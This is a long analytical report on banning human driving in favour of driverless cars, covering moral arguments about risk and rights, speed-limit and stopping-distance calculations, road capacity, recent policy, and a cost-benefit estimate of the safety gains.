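| Drive 10 miles drunk | Drive 10 miles sober | 1 in 590,000 |
| Drive 3,000 miles sober for fun | Stay at home | 1 in 39,000 |

The sober road trip adds about 15 times as much risk as the short drunk drive, so no limit on the total risk a person adds could allow the road trip and forbid the drunk drive. Ratoff could set the limit per mile instead, but it isn't clear why a death matters less when the driver has travelled further. It seems more natural to say that the drunk driver could have avoided the risk by giving up very little, while the traveller would have had to give up a whole holiday. But then what a person must give up to avoid a risk matters as well as the size of the risk, which is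 much closer to Bhargava and Berkey's view.

Ratoff's view also makes ordinary traffic laws hard to justify. Ratoff says that speeding adds much more risk than refusing a driverless car, and gives the example of driving at 150 mph, but most speeding is far less dangerous than that. If machines are 80% safer than people, refusing one adds 80% of the risk that a human driver normally poses. Speeding adds more than that only if it makes a driver over 80% more dangerous, and driving at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone surely doesn't. By Ratoff's standard, then, the state has no right to forbid it. Ratoff could reply that speed limits restrict some harmless drivers to stop the dangerous ones, but a supporter of a ban on human driving could defend the ban in the same way.

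### Do small risks add up?

The tiny risks in the table add up to many deaths across a whole country. If machines had driven every American mile in 2025 at the same invented rate, about 30,000 fewer people would have died. The legal scholar Michael Dorf bases the case for a ban on totals like this.

Ratoff replies that rights take priority over total benefit. Redistributing 99.9% of Jeff Bezos's property might make the world much better, but Ratoff thinks it would still be wrong because Bezos has a right to it. The example shows at most that a large benefit doesn't justify every restriction. Having to ride in a car instead of driving it is a much smaller loss than losing nearly everything you own.

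There is a deeper disagreement about whether to measure the risk from each driver or from all drivers together. If we divide the third-party deaths of 2024 among about 340 million Americans, each person had between a 1 in 40,000 and a 1 in 13,000 chance of being killed this way. No single driver imposed a risk anywhere near that large on any one person, so if people only have rights against individual drivers, perhaps nobody violated them. But people might also have a right against the state, which builds the roads and licenses the drivers, to be protected from danger that it could easily prevent. In that case the total risk matters. Ratoff considers only what one driver does to others, so his argument doesn't rule out such a right.

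### A right to drive

Ratoff leaves it to supporters of a ban to show that drivers violate someone's rights. Opponents could go further and argue that people have a right to drive. Kranak (2020), in *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, tries to derive one from rights that most people already accept, such as freedom of movement, and concludes that this doesn't work. The argument may fail because a good enough driverless car could take people everywhere they can drive now.

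Kranak then concludes that the consequences of driving do support a right to drive. But because manual driving also endangers people who are not driving and damages property, Kranak thinks the right extends only to non-public roads. In practice, this is close to Bhargava and Berkey's position, though they start from a duty rather than a right. Whether the law recognises a right to drive is a separate question.

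Some people value driving because they are in control, and a ban would take that freedom from them. North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* raises the concern that if machines make our decisions, we will become less able to make our own. It argues that a duty to use driverless cars would need unusually strong evidence, because it limits people's freedom. It also points out that these cars would give more freedom to people who can't drive for medical reasons and now depend on other people's schedules. The concern about decisions seems too broad, since it would also apply to train passengers, who don't make any driving decisions either.

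### How good does the alternative have to be?

Bhargava and Berkey's argument applies only when a driverless car is about as useful as a manually driven one. Turner thinks the standard should depend on how much harm is at stake. Turner's basic principle is that it is wrong to continue a harmful practice if a less harmful alternative is affordable, accessible and does the same job. But it is often hard to say whether an alternative does the same job. People can work or sleep in a driverless car, but they can't steer it. A bus might be just as fast but less private.

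Turner therefore adds a sliding scale. The more harm a practice causes, and the more harm the alternative would prevent, the less perfect the alternative has to be. On this view, some people who drive short distances in cities might already have a duty to take a bus or cycle instead, though not people in rural areas without buses. Bhargava and Berkey are more lenient, because they think the inconvenience of public transport is a good enough excuse.

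Turner also requires both the harm and the reduction in harm to be significant, so that the principle doesn't condemn almost everything. Driving passes this test because Turner counts the deaths and injuries from all driving, but it fails when Ratoff considers one drive at a time.

Turner also says that a practice can be wrong without being illegal, and that the principle doesn't automatically justify a ban. A law becomes easier to justify when people won't switch voluntarily. Seat belts were standard in American cars by the late 1960s, but in 1984 only about 14% of drivers and passengers chose to wear them, and it took state laws to raise that share. Seat belt laws still let people drive, though, so a driving ban would be a bigger loss for people who enjoy driving.

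### What if you drive better than the machine?

A small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths, according to Sparrow and Howard, so a machine could be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers. In the earlier example of ten drivers, nine had a risk of 1 and one had a risk of 7, an average of 1.6. Suppose a driverless car has a risk of 1.2. If everyone switched to one, the total risk would fall from 16 to 12, but nine of the ten would travel more dangerously than before. By Bhargava and Berkey's principle, only the reckless driver would have a duty to switch. If the difference in risk were significant, the careful drivers would have a duty not to switch.

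Sparrow and Howard explain that the answer depends on your moral theory. If you care only about overall results, you should introduce driverless cars as soon as they are safer than the average driver. If you think we owe something to each individual, as followers of Kant do, you might wait until they are safer than most drivers, or even the best one. Sparrow and Howard expect machines to go from surpassing the average driver to surpassing the best quickly, so they don't think the choice will matter for long. If it does, they think governments should go by overall results, because waiting would risk many lives to avoid risking a few.

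Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2015) give a reason to take the careful driver's complaint seriously. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, they argue that whether a safety technology is in your interest depends on how it changes your risk, not on what happens to you. If flying from Egypt to South Africa is safer than taking a boat, flying is the sensible choice even if the plane crashes. By the same reasoning, switching to driverless cars would be against the interests of someone who is already safer driving themselves.

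Few people are likely to be in that position on the streets where Waymo operates, since its cars did better even in the toughest comparison, against sober people in newer cars. There is no such record for country roads, so a careful driver there still has a reasonable objection.

You also can't easily tell whether you are one of the careful drivers, because most people think they are better than average. The North Dakota essay cites a survey in which only 18% said they would be comfortable with driverless cars that were as safe as the average human driver, and 61% wanted them to be much safer than the safest human driver or never to cause a serious collision.

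The law could require drivers to judge their own ability. Müller and Gogoll point out that German drivers already have to do this on motorways without a general speed limit. They must choose a speed that suits the road, the weather, the traffic and their own skill, and a court can hold them liable for a crash if they were going too fast. But a rule like this would be hardest on new drivers, who would be among the first to have a duty to stop driving, before they had enough practice to become good at it. Over time, few people might be left who could say they were safer than the machine.

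### Facts and values

Better evidence would settle some of these disagreements. Bhargava and Berkey's conclusion depends on what driverless cars cost, where people can get them and how safe they are outside cities. If driverless rides stayed twice as expensive as driving, most people would do nothing wrong by driving themselves, even if the machines were far safer. But crash data could not settle whether the pleasure of driving justifies a 1 in 15 million chance of a death, or whether the state should act on risks that are tiny for each driver but large for the whole country.

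On Ratoff's view, no improvement in machines could ever justify a ban on human driving. If a driverless car never hurt anyone, Y would be zero, so refusing to use it would add X, exactly as much risk as a drive for fun, which Ratoff allows. Only an increase in X could justify a ban, and human drivers would have to become so dangerous that even a drive for fun violated other people's rights. Deskilling is therefore the main thing that could change Ratoff's conclusion, though it is almost irrelevant to Bhargava and Berkey's argument.

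## Could speed limits rise if only machines drove?

Some supporters of a ban on human driving say drivers would save time in return for what they give up for other people's safety. In *Driving in the Networked Age* (2015), LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman imagined driverless cars traveling at 90 mph, almost bumper to bumper, on freeways carrying six or eight times as much traffic as before. He suggested that cities start by closing some streets to human drivers. The essay gives no source for the traffic figure, and higher speeds and shorter gaps are hard to combine.

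### Why roads have speed limits

Early motorists had to drive at a "reasonable and prudent" speed, and American drivers still do. Farmer (2019), in *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*, describes how governments added numbers to this rule as vehicles got faster. Britain set limits of 10 mph on open roads and 5 mph in towns in 1861, and Connecticut set one of 12 mph in 1901. The US federal government later imposed limits for reasons other than safety, with 35 mph during the Second World War to save fuel and rubber and 55 mph in 1974 to save oil.

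Economists justify speed limits by the harm that drivers do to others. A driver who speeds up gets all the time saved, while other people bear part of the crash risk and breathe the exhaust. Drivers therefore tend to choose a higher speed than would be best for everyone.

Engineers have often set speed limits near the speed that 85% of drivers stay under. The national manual on road signs now discourages this method in cities and suburbs, according to IIHS. The method wouldn't make sense for driverless cars, which travel at whatever speed their software allows. Lawmakers would have to choose a limit directly, starting from a car's stopping distance.

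### What a quicker response is worth

A car travelling at speed v, whose driver takes time t to respond and then brakes at rate a, stops in this distance:

v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

At 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, a surprised driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond travels about 44 metres before braking. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 m/s², takes another 60 metres, for a total of 104 metres. If a machine responds in 0.3 seconds, it can stop in the same distance from about 81 mph. On a 30-mile trip, the higher speed saves about 5.4 minutes. It also raises the energy of a crash by about 54%, because energy grows with the square of speed.

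The 0.3-second reaction time is an assumption, and it applies only to hazards the software recognises at once. The Waymos that drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in 2026 did so because their software misread the roadworks or chose the wrong response, and faster reactions would not have helped.

The next table keeps the 104 metres and changes the grip. The braking rates are rough assumptions.

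| Conditions | Braking | Fastest speed that allows a stop, person | Same, machine | Extra crash energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, dry road | 7 m/s² | 65 mph | 81 mph | 54% |
| Loaded lorry, dry road | 5 m/s² | 57 mph | 69 mph | 45% |
| Car, wet road | 4 m/s² | 52 mph | 62 mph | 39% |
| Car, packed snow | 2 m/s² | 39 mph | 44 mph | 26% |

Quick reactions help less on a slippery road, because most of the stopping distance is braking distance. A machine that can see only 104 metres ahead in the rain should drive slower than 65 mph, so any higher limit would have to drop in bad weather. The limit would also have to be lower for lorries.

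Driving at 81 mph uses up all the safety a machine gains by reacting faster. Suppose a stationary lorry comes into view 69 metres ahead. A machine at 65 mph stops just in time. A person at 65 mph hits the lorry at about 49 mph, and so does a machine at 81 mph. If the lorry is closer than about 44 metres, the faster machine hits it harder than the person would. A supporter of a ban therefore can't promise the full benefit of the machine's 1.2-second reaction advantage in both safety and speed. Machines would keep their other advantages at any speed, since they don't drink, text or fall asleep.

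Higher speeds offer much less benefit near pedestrians. By the same formula, a machine driving at 38 mph could stop in the same distance as a person driving at 25 mph. But suppose a child steps out 10 metres ahead. A surprised person driving at 25 mph hits the child before touching the brake. A machine at 25 mph brakes and hits the child at about 13 mph, while a machine at 38 mph hits the child at about 33 mph. On streets like these, using the machine's quicker response to make collisions less severe is worth far more than using it to shorten trips.

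### Roads built for 85 mph

Higher limits make the most sense on freeways, but engineers design American freeways for speeds of at most about 75 to 85 mph, according to *High-Speed Buses on Freeways* (Moeinaddini, 2025), a research review for the California Department of Transportation. Above those speeds, a driver coming over a hill or round a bend often can't see far enough ahead to stop. Texas's standards for faster roads call for 1,010 feet of clear view at 85 mph and 1,330 feet at 100 mph.

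A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes gently, at about 3.4 m/s², would need these distances to stop. A machine that responded in 0.3 seconds and braked just as gently could stop within 1,010 feet from about 100 mph. So machines might be able to go faster than 85 mph over hills that limit people to that speed, provided their sensors can recognise a stopped car 300 metres away.

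Bends limit speed more strictly, because the sideways force on a car is 38% greater at 100 mph than at 85, however fast the driver reacts. The Texas standards also require at least 100 feet of clear ground for vehicles that leave the lane on a 100 mph road, compared with 80 feet at 85 mph. States could therefore raise limits for machines on straight freeways fairly cheaply, but elsewhere they might have to rebuild the road.

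### What happened when limits rose

American states have raised speed limits for human drivers several times. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit on rural interstates, the main long-distance freeways, from 55 to 65 mph, and 38 states had done so by the end of the year. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, a 2004 paper by the economists Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone, compared states that raised the limit with states that kept it. Average speeds rose by only 2.5 mph, or about 4%, but fatality rates rose by roughly 35%.

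In states that raised their speed limits, people saved about 125,000 hours of travel for each extra death. Ashenfelter and Greenstone valued those hours at the average wage, about $12 an hour, and got $1.54 million per death in 1997 prices. They treated this as the most the public would pay to prevent a death, reasoning that the states must have thought the time was worth more than the lives.

This design is weakened by the fact that states differ in more than their speed limits. To avoid this problem, van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, compared roads within California, Oregon and Washington. Some highways there had to stay at 55 mph because they were not officially rural interstates, though many were similar to them. Where the limit rose by 10 mph, cars went 3 to 4 mph faster, crashes rose by 9% to 15% and fatal crashes by 34% to 60%. The air near the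 affected freeways had 14% to 24% more carbon monoxide, and fetal deaths late in pregnancy were 9% more common there.

The comparison roads differed considerably from the rural interstates. In Oregon before the change, rural interstates had 0.82 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, while the other rural highways had 3.76 and the urban ones 0.46. The method still works if crashes on all these roads would have followed the same trend without the change, which is plausible but can't be checked directly.

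Van Benthem estimated that the higher limit's total costs were two to seven times its benefits. Many drivers still benefited overall because other people bore so much of the cost. The calculation uses the value of a statistical life, the amount economists assign to small reductions in risk that together prevent one death. Going faster was worthwhile for the driver at any value up to $6.0 million, but for society only at values up to a cutoff of between $0.9 million and $2.0 million.

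Farmer's study for IIHS covered every state from 1993 to 2017 and adjusted for unemployment, seat belt use and the share of young people. Each 5 mph increase in a state's top limit was associated with 8.5% more deaths per mile on interstates and freeways (95% range 5.5% to 11.5%) and 2.8% more on other roads. Farmer estimated 36,760 extra deaths over the 25 years, 23,122 of them on other roads. The figure for other roads is less reliable because the study used only each state's highest limit, which mostly applies to freeways.

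A few researchers disagree that higher limits kill people. Farmer mentions a 1991 study that found that the rise in deaths faded after a year, as drivers got used to the new speeds. Another, from 1994, found that total road deaths fell by 3% to 5% after the 1987 change, perhaps because police could spend more time on more dangerous roads. Most other estimates for the rural interstates alone are increases of 15% or more.

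It is hard to know how much of this rise in deaths would apply to machines. A 4% rise in speed adds only about 8% to crash energy, so energy alone can't explain 35% more deaths. A common rule of thumb, that deaths rise with the fourth power of average speed, implies a 17% increase. Late reactions and loss of control presumably explain some of the rest, and machines might avoid those.

If the invented machine rate from the earlier examples, 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles, applied at 65 mph, the fourth-power rule would raise it to about 0.48 at 81 mph, still less than half the 2025 American rate of 1.10. If deaths rose with speed as steeply as Ashenfelter and Greenstone found, the machine rate would reach about 1.05, and nearly all of the safety gain would be gone. Waymo's published safety record excludes freeways, so it can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

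### What a saved minute is worth

The 5.4 minutes saved on a 30-mile trip is probably too generous, because many people already drive faster than 65 mph. On free-flowing Southern California freeways, most vehicles travel at 70 to 80 mph, according to the Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Traffic Speed Versus Roadway Capacity*. Driverless cars that kept to a 65 mph limit would be slower than the people they replaced. A machine at 81 mph would save only 1.8 minutes compared with a person driving at 75 mph. Farmer notes that drivers tend to overestimate how much time they save by going fast.

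To economists, the value of travel time is the amount a person would pay to shorten a trip. They can estimate it from choices such as paying a toll for a faster road, or base it on wages, as Ashenfelter and Greenstone did. It is high for drivers partly because they can't do much else while driving. Passengers in a driverless car can work or sleep, so they would pay less to shorten the trip.

Suppose an hour of driving costs someone $20 and an hour of riding costs the same person $10 (both figures are invented). At 65 mph, a 30-mile trip costs $9.23 to drive and $4.62 to ride. Raising the speed to 81 mph saves the passenger about another $0.90. Switching from driving to riding therefore saves about five times as much as the higher speed does, and it requires neither a new limit nor a ban.

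Hoffman makes this point too, but understates it. Hoffman multiplies 210 million drivers by 101 minutes a day and gets about 5.3 billion hours a year behind the wheel. The correct total is about 129 billion hours, or roughly 5.3 billion days. Not all of that time would become useful, since some people can't read in a moving car, and many already talk or listen to something while driving.

### Fitting more cars on the road

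Raising the speed limit does little to help a crowded road. Drivers leave longer gaps as they speed up, so a lane carries the most traffic at a moderate speed. On some Southern California freeways, that speed is well below the legal limit. The University of Sydney's *Does slower driving make us go faster* (2018) puts the maximum at about 35 vehicles a minute in each lane, or one every 1.7 seconds. A lower limit can also make traffic steadier, because drivers going at similar speeds brake and change lanes less.

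Shorter gaps would help much more. Brad Templeton, who writes about driverless cars, says in *Would we ever ban human driving?* (2014) that people leave an average gap of just under two seconds and that a machine could eventually follow any vehicle at one second. Machines that exchange braking signals by radio could drive even closer together, in a line called a platoon. The table shows how many vehicles a lane could carry per hour if people follow at 1.9 seconds and machines at 1.0. The last column assumes that machines can follow each other at 0.5 seconds and that the cars are in random order.

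| Share of driverless cars | All machines follow at 1 second | Machines follow each other at 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 2,700 |
| 90% | 3,300 | 5,300 |
| 100% | 3,600 | 7,200 |

If driverless cars keep one-second gaps, road capacity rises with every car that switches, and the gain is about 30% when half the cars are driverless. Platoons add little until most cars are driverless, because a driverless car needs another one directly in front of it. With platoons, the biggest gain comes from replacing the last tenth of human drivers, which is the best capacity argument for banning human driving entirely. But closing a single lane to human drivers would achieve the same gain in that lane.

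Even 7,200 vehicles an hour is less than four times today's flow. Hoffman's six to eight times would mean one car every 0.24 to 0.32 seconds, with gaps of only about 4.5 to 8 metres at 90 mph. The cars would have to brake almost identically. If the car in front brakes from 90 mph at 7 m/s² and the one behind manages only 6, the second car needs 19 metres more to stop. No car in a platoon could therefore brake harder than the one with the weakest brakes, and a single fault could involve several cars. Templeton accepts that even half-second spacing carries some risk.

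Higher speeds would also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry, because gains in speed and capacity both use the time machines save by reacting quickly. If cars left enough room to stop completely, which almost nobody does, a lane of machines would carry about 1,400 vehicles an hour at 65 mph and 1,200 at 81 mph.

### Smoother traffic

Some jams have no visible cause. One driver brakes slightly too hard, the next brakes harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels back along the road. In an experiment that Raphael Stern and colleagues published in 2018, more than 20 cars drove round a circular track, and these waves appeared every time. When the researchers controlled the speed of one car, less than 5% of the vehicles, the waves died down. This benefit could therefore arrive long before a ban. However, the track had only one lane, and on a real road another driver may pull into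 the space that the steady car leaves.

Governments can also smooth traffic without driverless cars. On 1 June 2026, transport officials in Riverside County, California, switched on a system that manages traffic on eight miles of Interstate 15 by holding cars at the entrances, where drivers may wait up to four minutes to merge, according to TechSpot's *California tests smart freeway that could make drivers wait four minutes* (2026).

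### Junctions without traffic lights

If every car were driverless, junctions might not need traffic lights. Each car would radio ahead to reserve a few seconds in the middle of the junction, and cars from different directions would adjust their speeds to pass between one another. Templeton says this works only if every car is driverless, since a single human driver could cause a crash or make everyone else stop.

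A junction without traffic lights needs a very high share of driverless cars. Suppose eight cars approach at about the same time. If 90% of all cars are driverless, there is only a 43% chance that all eight are. If 99% are, the chance is 92%. A city would more or less have to ban human driving around the junction, or keep the lights and switch them off only when no human driver is near.

Pedestrians would still need to cross, and they can't reserve a time slot by radio. The busiest junctions often have the most people on foot, so they would need crossing signals or footbridges anyway. The idea suits junctions between large roads better than city centres.

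Another of Templeton's examples would ban human drivers from only some lanes. A lane could change direction during rush hour without barriers if only driverless cars used the lanes on either side of the boundary between opposing traffic.

### Sharing the road with people

Until human driving is banned or machines get their own lane, any faster and closer driving has to work among human drivers. A person who knows that a machine will always brake can cut in front of it without worrying. The machine loses a second or two each time it drops back, so twenty cut-ins on one trip would delay its passengers by well under a minute. But the cars behind have to brake as well, which can start the traffic waves that steady driving is supposed to prevent. Owners may also ask for cars that leave smaller gaps so that nobody can cut in. The problem is worse for platoons. At 65 mph, cars travelling half a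 second apart, measured from front bumper to front bumper, have about 9.5 metres between them, just enough room for an impatient driver to force a way in.

Templeton expects driverless cars to leave extra space around human drivers because they are less predictable. If so, each human driver would take up more road than today, and the capacity table slightly overstates how much mixed traffic a road can carry.

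Machines could have a higher limit than people on the same road, since the law already sets different limits for different vehicles. When the three states van Benthem studied raised limits for cars in 1987, California and Oregon kept lorries at 55 mph. But a lane of machines at 81 mph beside people at 65 would create a larger speed difference, which drivers changing lanes would have to judge correctly. That is a strong reason to put a barrier between the lanes.

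Cars would also have to get in and out of a fast lane. That is simple for a car that drives itself from door to door, but some cars may drive themselves only on the freeway, with a person driving at each end. Hoffman quotes Stanford professor Stefan Heck on research in which people who took back control needed 10 seconds to drive as well as a drunk driver and a minute to recover completely. At 65 mph, a car covers more than a mile in a minute. Drivers in Pipkorn's test-track study took over safely, but they had plenty of warning, so an exit from a machine-only lane would need a long slow stretch before anyone took the wheel.

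### Extra trips and extra energy

New traffic would fill some of the added capacity. The economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found in 2011 that driving in American cities grows roughly in proportion to the length of interstate lanes, because a clearer road attracts trips people would otherwise have skipped or made by another route. Templeton agrees this is a problem and would solve it by limiting how many cars may enter.

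Driverless cars also make travel easier, which is another reason to expect more of it. Mustapha Harb and colleagues tested this in 2018 by giving 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a chauffeur for a week, as a stand-in for a driverless car. The miles their vehicles travelled rose by 83%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the group was tiny, the chauffeur was free and the novelty might have worn off. Even an 83% increase would have a modest effect on safety. If machines had the invented rate of 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles, it would cut the deaths prevented from 0.90 to about 0.73 per 100 million of today's miles.

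Extra trips can benefit people, for example by letting them visit friends more often or live somewhere cheaper. But many people would use a faster road to make longer journeys instead of gaining free time. Trips without a passenger benefit people much less, and nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are already driven empty.

Driving faster uses more energy. Air resistance grows with the square of a car's speed, so it is 55% greater at 81 mph than at 65. If air resistance accounts for 60% of the energy a car uses at 65 mph (an assumed share), each mile at 81 mph takes about a third more energy. Templeton estimates that driving close together saves about 15% of fuel, which would still leave each mile using 13% more than at 65 mph. Electric cars don't emit the exhaust that van Benthem measured, but they lose range at high speed.

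### Faster and separate lanes since 2025

The most ambitious high-speed plan is for automated buses, which Caltrans is looking at running at 100 to 140 mph in their own freeway lanes. Moeinaddini's review concluded that this could work under controlled conditions after large investments in both buses and roads, with 80 to 100 mph as a fallback. Smart Cities Dive reports that automation would be essential because Caltrans doesn't expect a human driver to respond well enough at such speeds. *Forget high-speed rail* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that the trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles could take about three hours, instead of the seven to nine a bus takes now. Caltrans told DeGeurin that the idea is still exploratory.

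The Michigan Department of Transportation plans to turn one lane of Interstate 94 into an express lane for vehicles with suitable technology, probably separated by a physical barrier. The project's developer, Cavnue, opened a three-mile pilot lane in July 2024. In May 2025 the federal government gave environmental clearance to the full 39-mile route between Ann Arbor and Detroit (Cavnue, 2025). The state's listed aims include safety, better pavement and more reliable public transport, but not a higher speed limit. Washtenaw County, at the Ann Arbor end, opposes the lanes, which might one day be reserved for self-driving vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *Michigan County Board Opposes I-94 Self-Driving Corridor*.

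In Japan, separate lanes are mainly for freight. Since 3 March 2025 the country has tested a priority lane for self-driving lorries on part of the New Tomei Expressway between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Start of Demonstrations for Self-driving Trucks on the New Tomei Expressway*, 2025). This affects human drivers very little, because the lane applies only when the road is quiet.

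Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) also wants to build "autoflow roads", on which unmanned vehicles would carry goods between Tokyo and Osaka. The roads would run along the middle of expressways or underneath them, and the ministry hopes to open the first sections in the mid-2030s, according to *Japan to test autoflow roads for self-driving freight vehicles* (Tuoi Tre News, 2025). It expects them to cover 8% to 22% of a future shortage of freight capacity. They would add road space for unmanned vehicles without taking any from human drivers.

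There is no comparable plan for private cars, and Waymo can no longer use some of the roads where one would make sense. *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) reports that Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. A year later, California barred its cars from freeways at any speed.

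A bill by Arizona state representative Nick Kupper would remove posted speed limits for human drivers on part of Interstate 8 between Casa Grande and Yuma for two years (Fischer, *Bill would remove speed limits on stretch of Arizona highway*, 2026). Kupper thinks drivers on rural highways might slow down and crash less without a limit (Fischer, *Bill would see how drivers on a rural highway behave*, 2026). But when the limit on rural interstates rose in 1987, drivers sped up and more of them died.

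## Would the gains from a ban exceed its costs?

The economic case for a ban on human driving depends mainly on preventing crashes, because the time people would save from higher speeds is worth little compared with the lives machines might save. For the United States, a rough calculation puts the gain at about 19 cents for every mile a machine drives instead of a person, or about $2,200 a year per vehicle. Cautious assumptions lower the yearly figure to $390, and generous ones raise it to $6,700. A ban is worthwhile only if replacing a person's driving costs less than the gain.

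### What it is worth to prevent a death

To compare lives with money, American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to save one life on average. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the official figure for 2025, up from $9.1 million in 2012 because prices and incomes have risen.

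The method comes from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), which also sets a low value of $5.2 million and a high value of $12.9 million for analysts to test. Increased by the same percentage as the main figure, those values are now about $8.1 million and $20.1 million.

The guidance values an injury as a share of a death, from 0.3% for a minor injury to 10.5% for a serious one and 26.6% for a severe one. The number of injuries is less certain. The legal scholar Michael Dorf wrote in a 2016 Verdict column, *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?*, that crashes seriously injured over four million Americans in 2015. Most of those injuries must have been minor, because in Waymo's human benchmark only about one injury crash in 18 kills or seriously injures anyone.

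If one in 18 of the four million injuries was serious and the rest were minor, the injuries did about as much harm as 35,000 deaths. Crashes killed 35,484 people that year, so counting injuries roughly doubles the harm from deaths alone. If every injury was minor, counting them adds only a third, and if the serious ones were severe, it triples the harm.

### City results and country roads

Waymo's safety record comes from city streets, but 48% of the Americans who died in or on vehicles in 2024 died in rural areas. Its cars do best at intersections, while many rural deaths happen when a car runs off the road or meets oncoming traffic at high speed. At those speeds, sensors have to recognise hazards from further away, and a crash far from a hospital is more dangerous whoever was driving. But machines don't drink or fall asleep, so they might save even more lives on country roads than in cities.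 Nobody has published data from enough driverless miles on country roads to show whether they would.

The places with the most to gain may therefore be those with the least evidence. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) estimates 1.60 deaths per 100 million miles in largely rural Mississippi and 0.49 in Massachusetts for the first three months of 2026. If machines prevented the same share of deaths in both states, each mile they drove would save about three times as many lives in Mississippi as in Massachusetts.

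Suppose machines prevent 80% of road deaths in cities, which Waymo's record suggests but doesn't yet prove. Nationally, they would prevent 80% of deaths if they do as well in rural areas, 61% if they prevent 40% of rural deaths, and 42% if they prevent none.

### Low, middle and high cases

The calculation also needs a death rate for the human drivers whom machines would replace. The rate was 1.10 in 2025, close to the 1.08 recorded in 2014. Road deaths had fallen for 16 quarters in a row by March 2026, according to NHTSA, but that fall mostly undid the rise during the pandemic, so it gives little reason to expect that human driving will soon be much safer. The middle case keeps the 2025 rate. The low case leaves out deaths in alcohol-related crashes, in case drunk drivers switch to driverless cars without a ban, and the high case assumes that people become 10% worse at driving.

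| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers' deaths per 100 million miles | 0.77 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Share of deaths that machines prevent | 42% | 61% | 80% |
| Value of preventing one death | $8.1 million | $14.2 million | $20.1 million |
| Increase to account for injuries | × 1.3 | × 2 | × 3 |
| **Gain per mile** | 3 cents | 19 cents | 58 cents |
| **Gain per vehicle per year** | $390 | $2,200 | $6,700 |
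| **Deaths prevented per year, if machines replaced all human driving** | 10,700 | 22,300 | 32,200 |

The gain per mile is the product of the first four rows divided by 100 million. Americans drove about 3,324 billion miles in 2025, or 11,500 miles for each of the country's 289 million cars and light trucks. The per-vehicle figure is slightly too high because the total includes miles driven by heavy trucks. In the middle case, replacing all human driving would be worth about $630 billion a year.

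The low and high cases are extreme because they set every input low or every input high. Changing any one input to its low value cuts the middle gain by less than half. Valuing lives as state governments apparently did when they raised speed limits in 1987 would cut it by more. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's figure of $1.54 million per death is about $3.1 million in today's prices, which would reduce the middle gain to about $480 a vehicle. A government that accepts extra deaths for faster roads would be inconsistent if it then valued a life at $14.2 million to justify a ban.

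Time savings add little to these figures. At the invented value of $10 used earlier for an hour in a driverless car, travelling at 81 mph instead of 65 saves about 3 cents a mile. That would be worth $350 a year for each vehicle if it applied to every mile, but there is no saving on roads where speeds can't rise. Being free to work or sleep on the way is a larger gain, but it doesn't require a ban.

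### The cost of replacing the cars

S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) reports that there are 289 million vehicles in the US and that owners scrap about 4.5% of them each year. At that rate, half of them would still be in use in about 15 years. A Toyota executive told Kirchner (2026), in *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity*, that the average age has since reached a record 13 years.

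The average new vehicle costs over $51,000 (Rubin, 2026, *The average cost for a new vehicle in the U.S.*). Replacing every vehicle on the road at that price would cost $14.7 trillion, or 23 years of gains at the middle estimate, but people would eventually replace most of those vehicles without a ban. The cost of the ban is therefore the value of the use left in cars that people have to scrap early, plus any extra price for a car that drives itself.

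Factories would limit how soon a ban could start. Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) forecasts sales of 16.1 million cars and light trucks in 2026. At that pace, it would take 18 years to replace all the cars and light trucks on U.S. roads.

A fleet of shared taxis would need fewer vehicles. By June 2026, Waymo's roughly 3,800 cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or about 55,000 miles a year each. Nearly half of its California miles are empty, so one taxi carries passengers about as far as 2.4 ordinary cars do. At that rate, the country would need about 120 million taxis, which is still more than seven years of sales, and it would need more taxis to cope with rush hour.

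The safety gain also depends heavily on keeping the taxis occupied. If taxis drove two miles for every passenger mile, and empty miles were as dangerous as the others, the middle estimate of the gain would fall from 19 cents to about 7. This overstates the drop, because an empty car has no passenger to kill.

Driverless cars have no settled retail price, because most of those in service are taxis. If a car lasts 13 years and the buyer pays 5% interest, the gain would justify paying up to about $3,700 extra for a driverless car in the low case, $21,000 in the middle case and $63,000 in the high case. That amount has to cover sensors, software, remote staff and extra maintenance.

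### Waiting, pleasure and fear

A driver with a car outside doesn't have to wait for a ride. Suppose a taxi takes five minutes to arrive and an hour of waiting costs someone $20, the same invented figure used earlier for an hour of driving. Each wait then costs $1.67, or 17 cents a mile on a ten-mile trip, which nearly cancels the middle gain. On a three-mile trip, it costs 56 cents a mile. The U.S. Department of Transportation sets separate values for waiting and travelling, and passengers usually dislike waiting more. Taxis would have to be very close by, or cheaper than owning a car, to make up for the wait.

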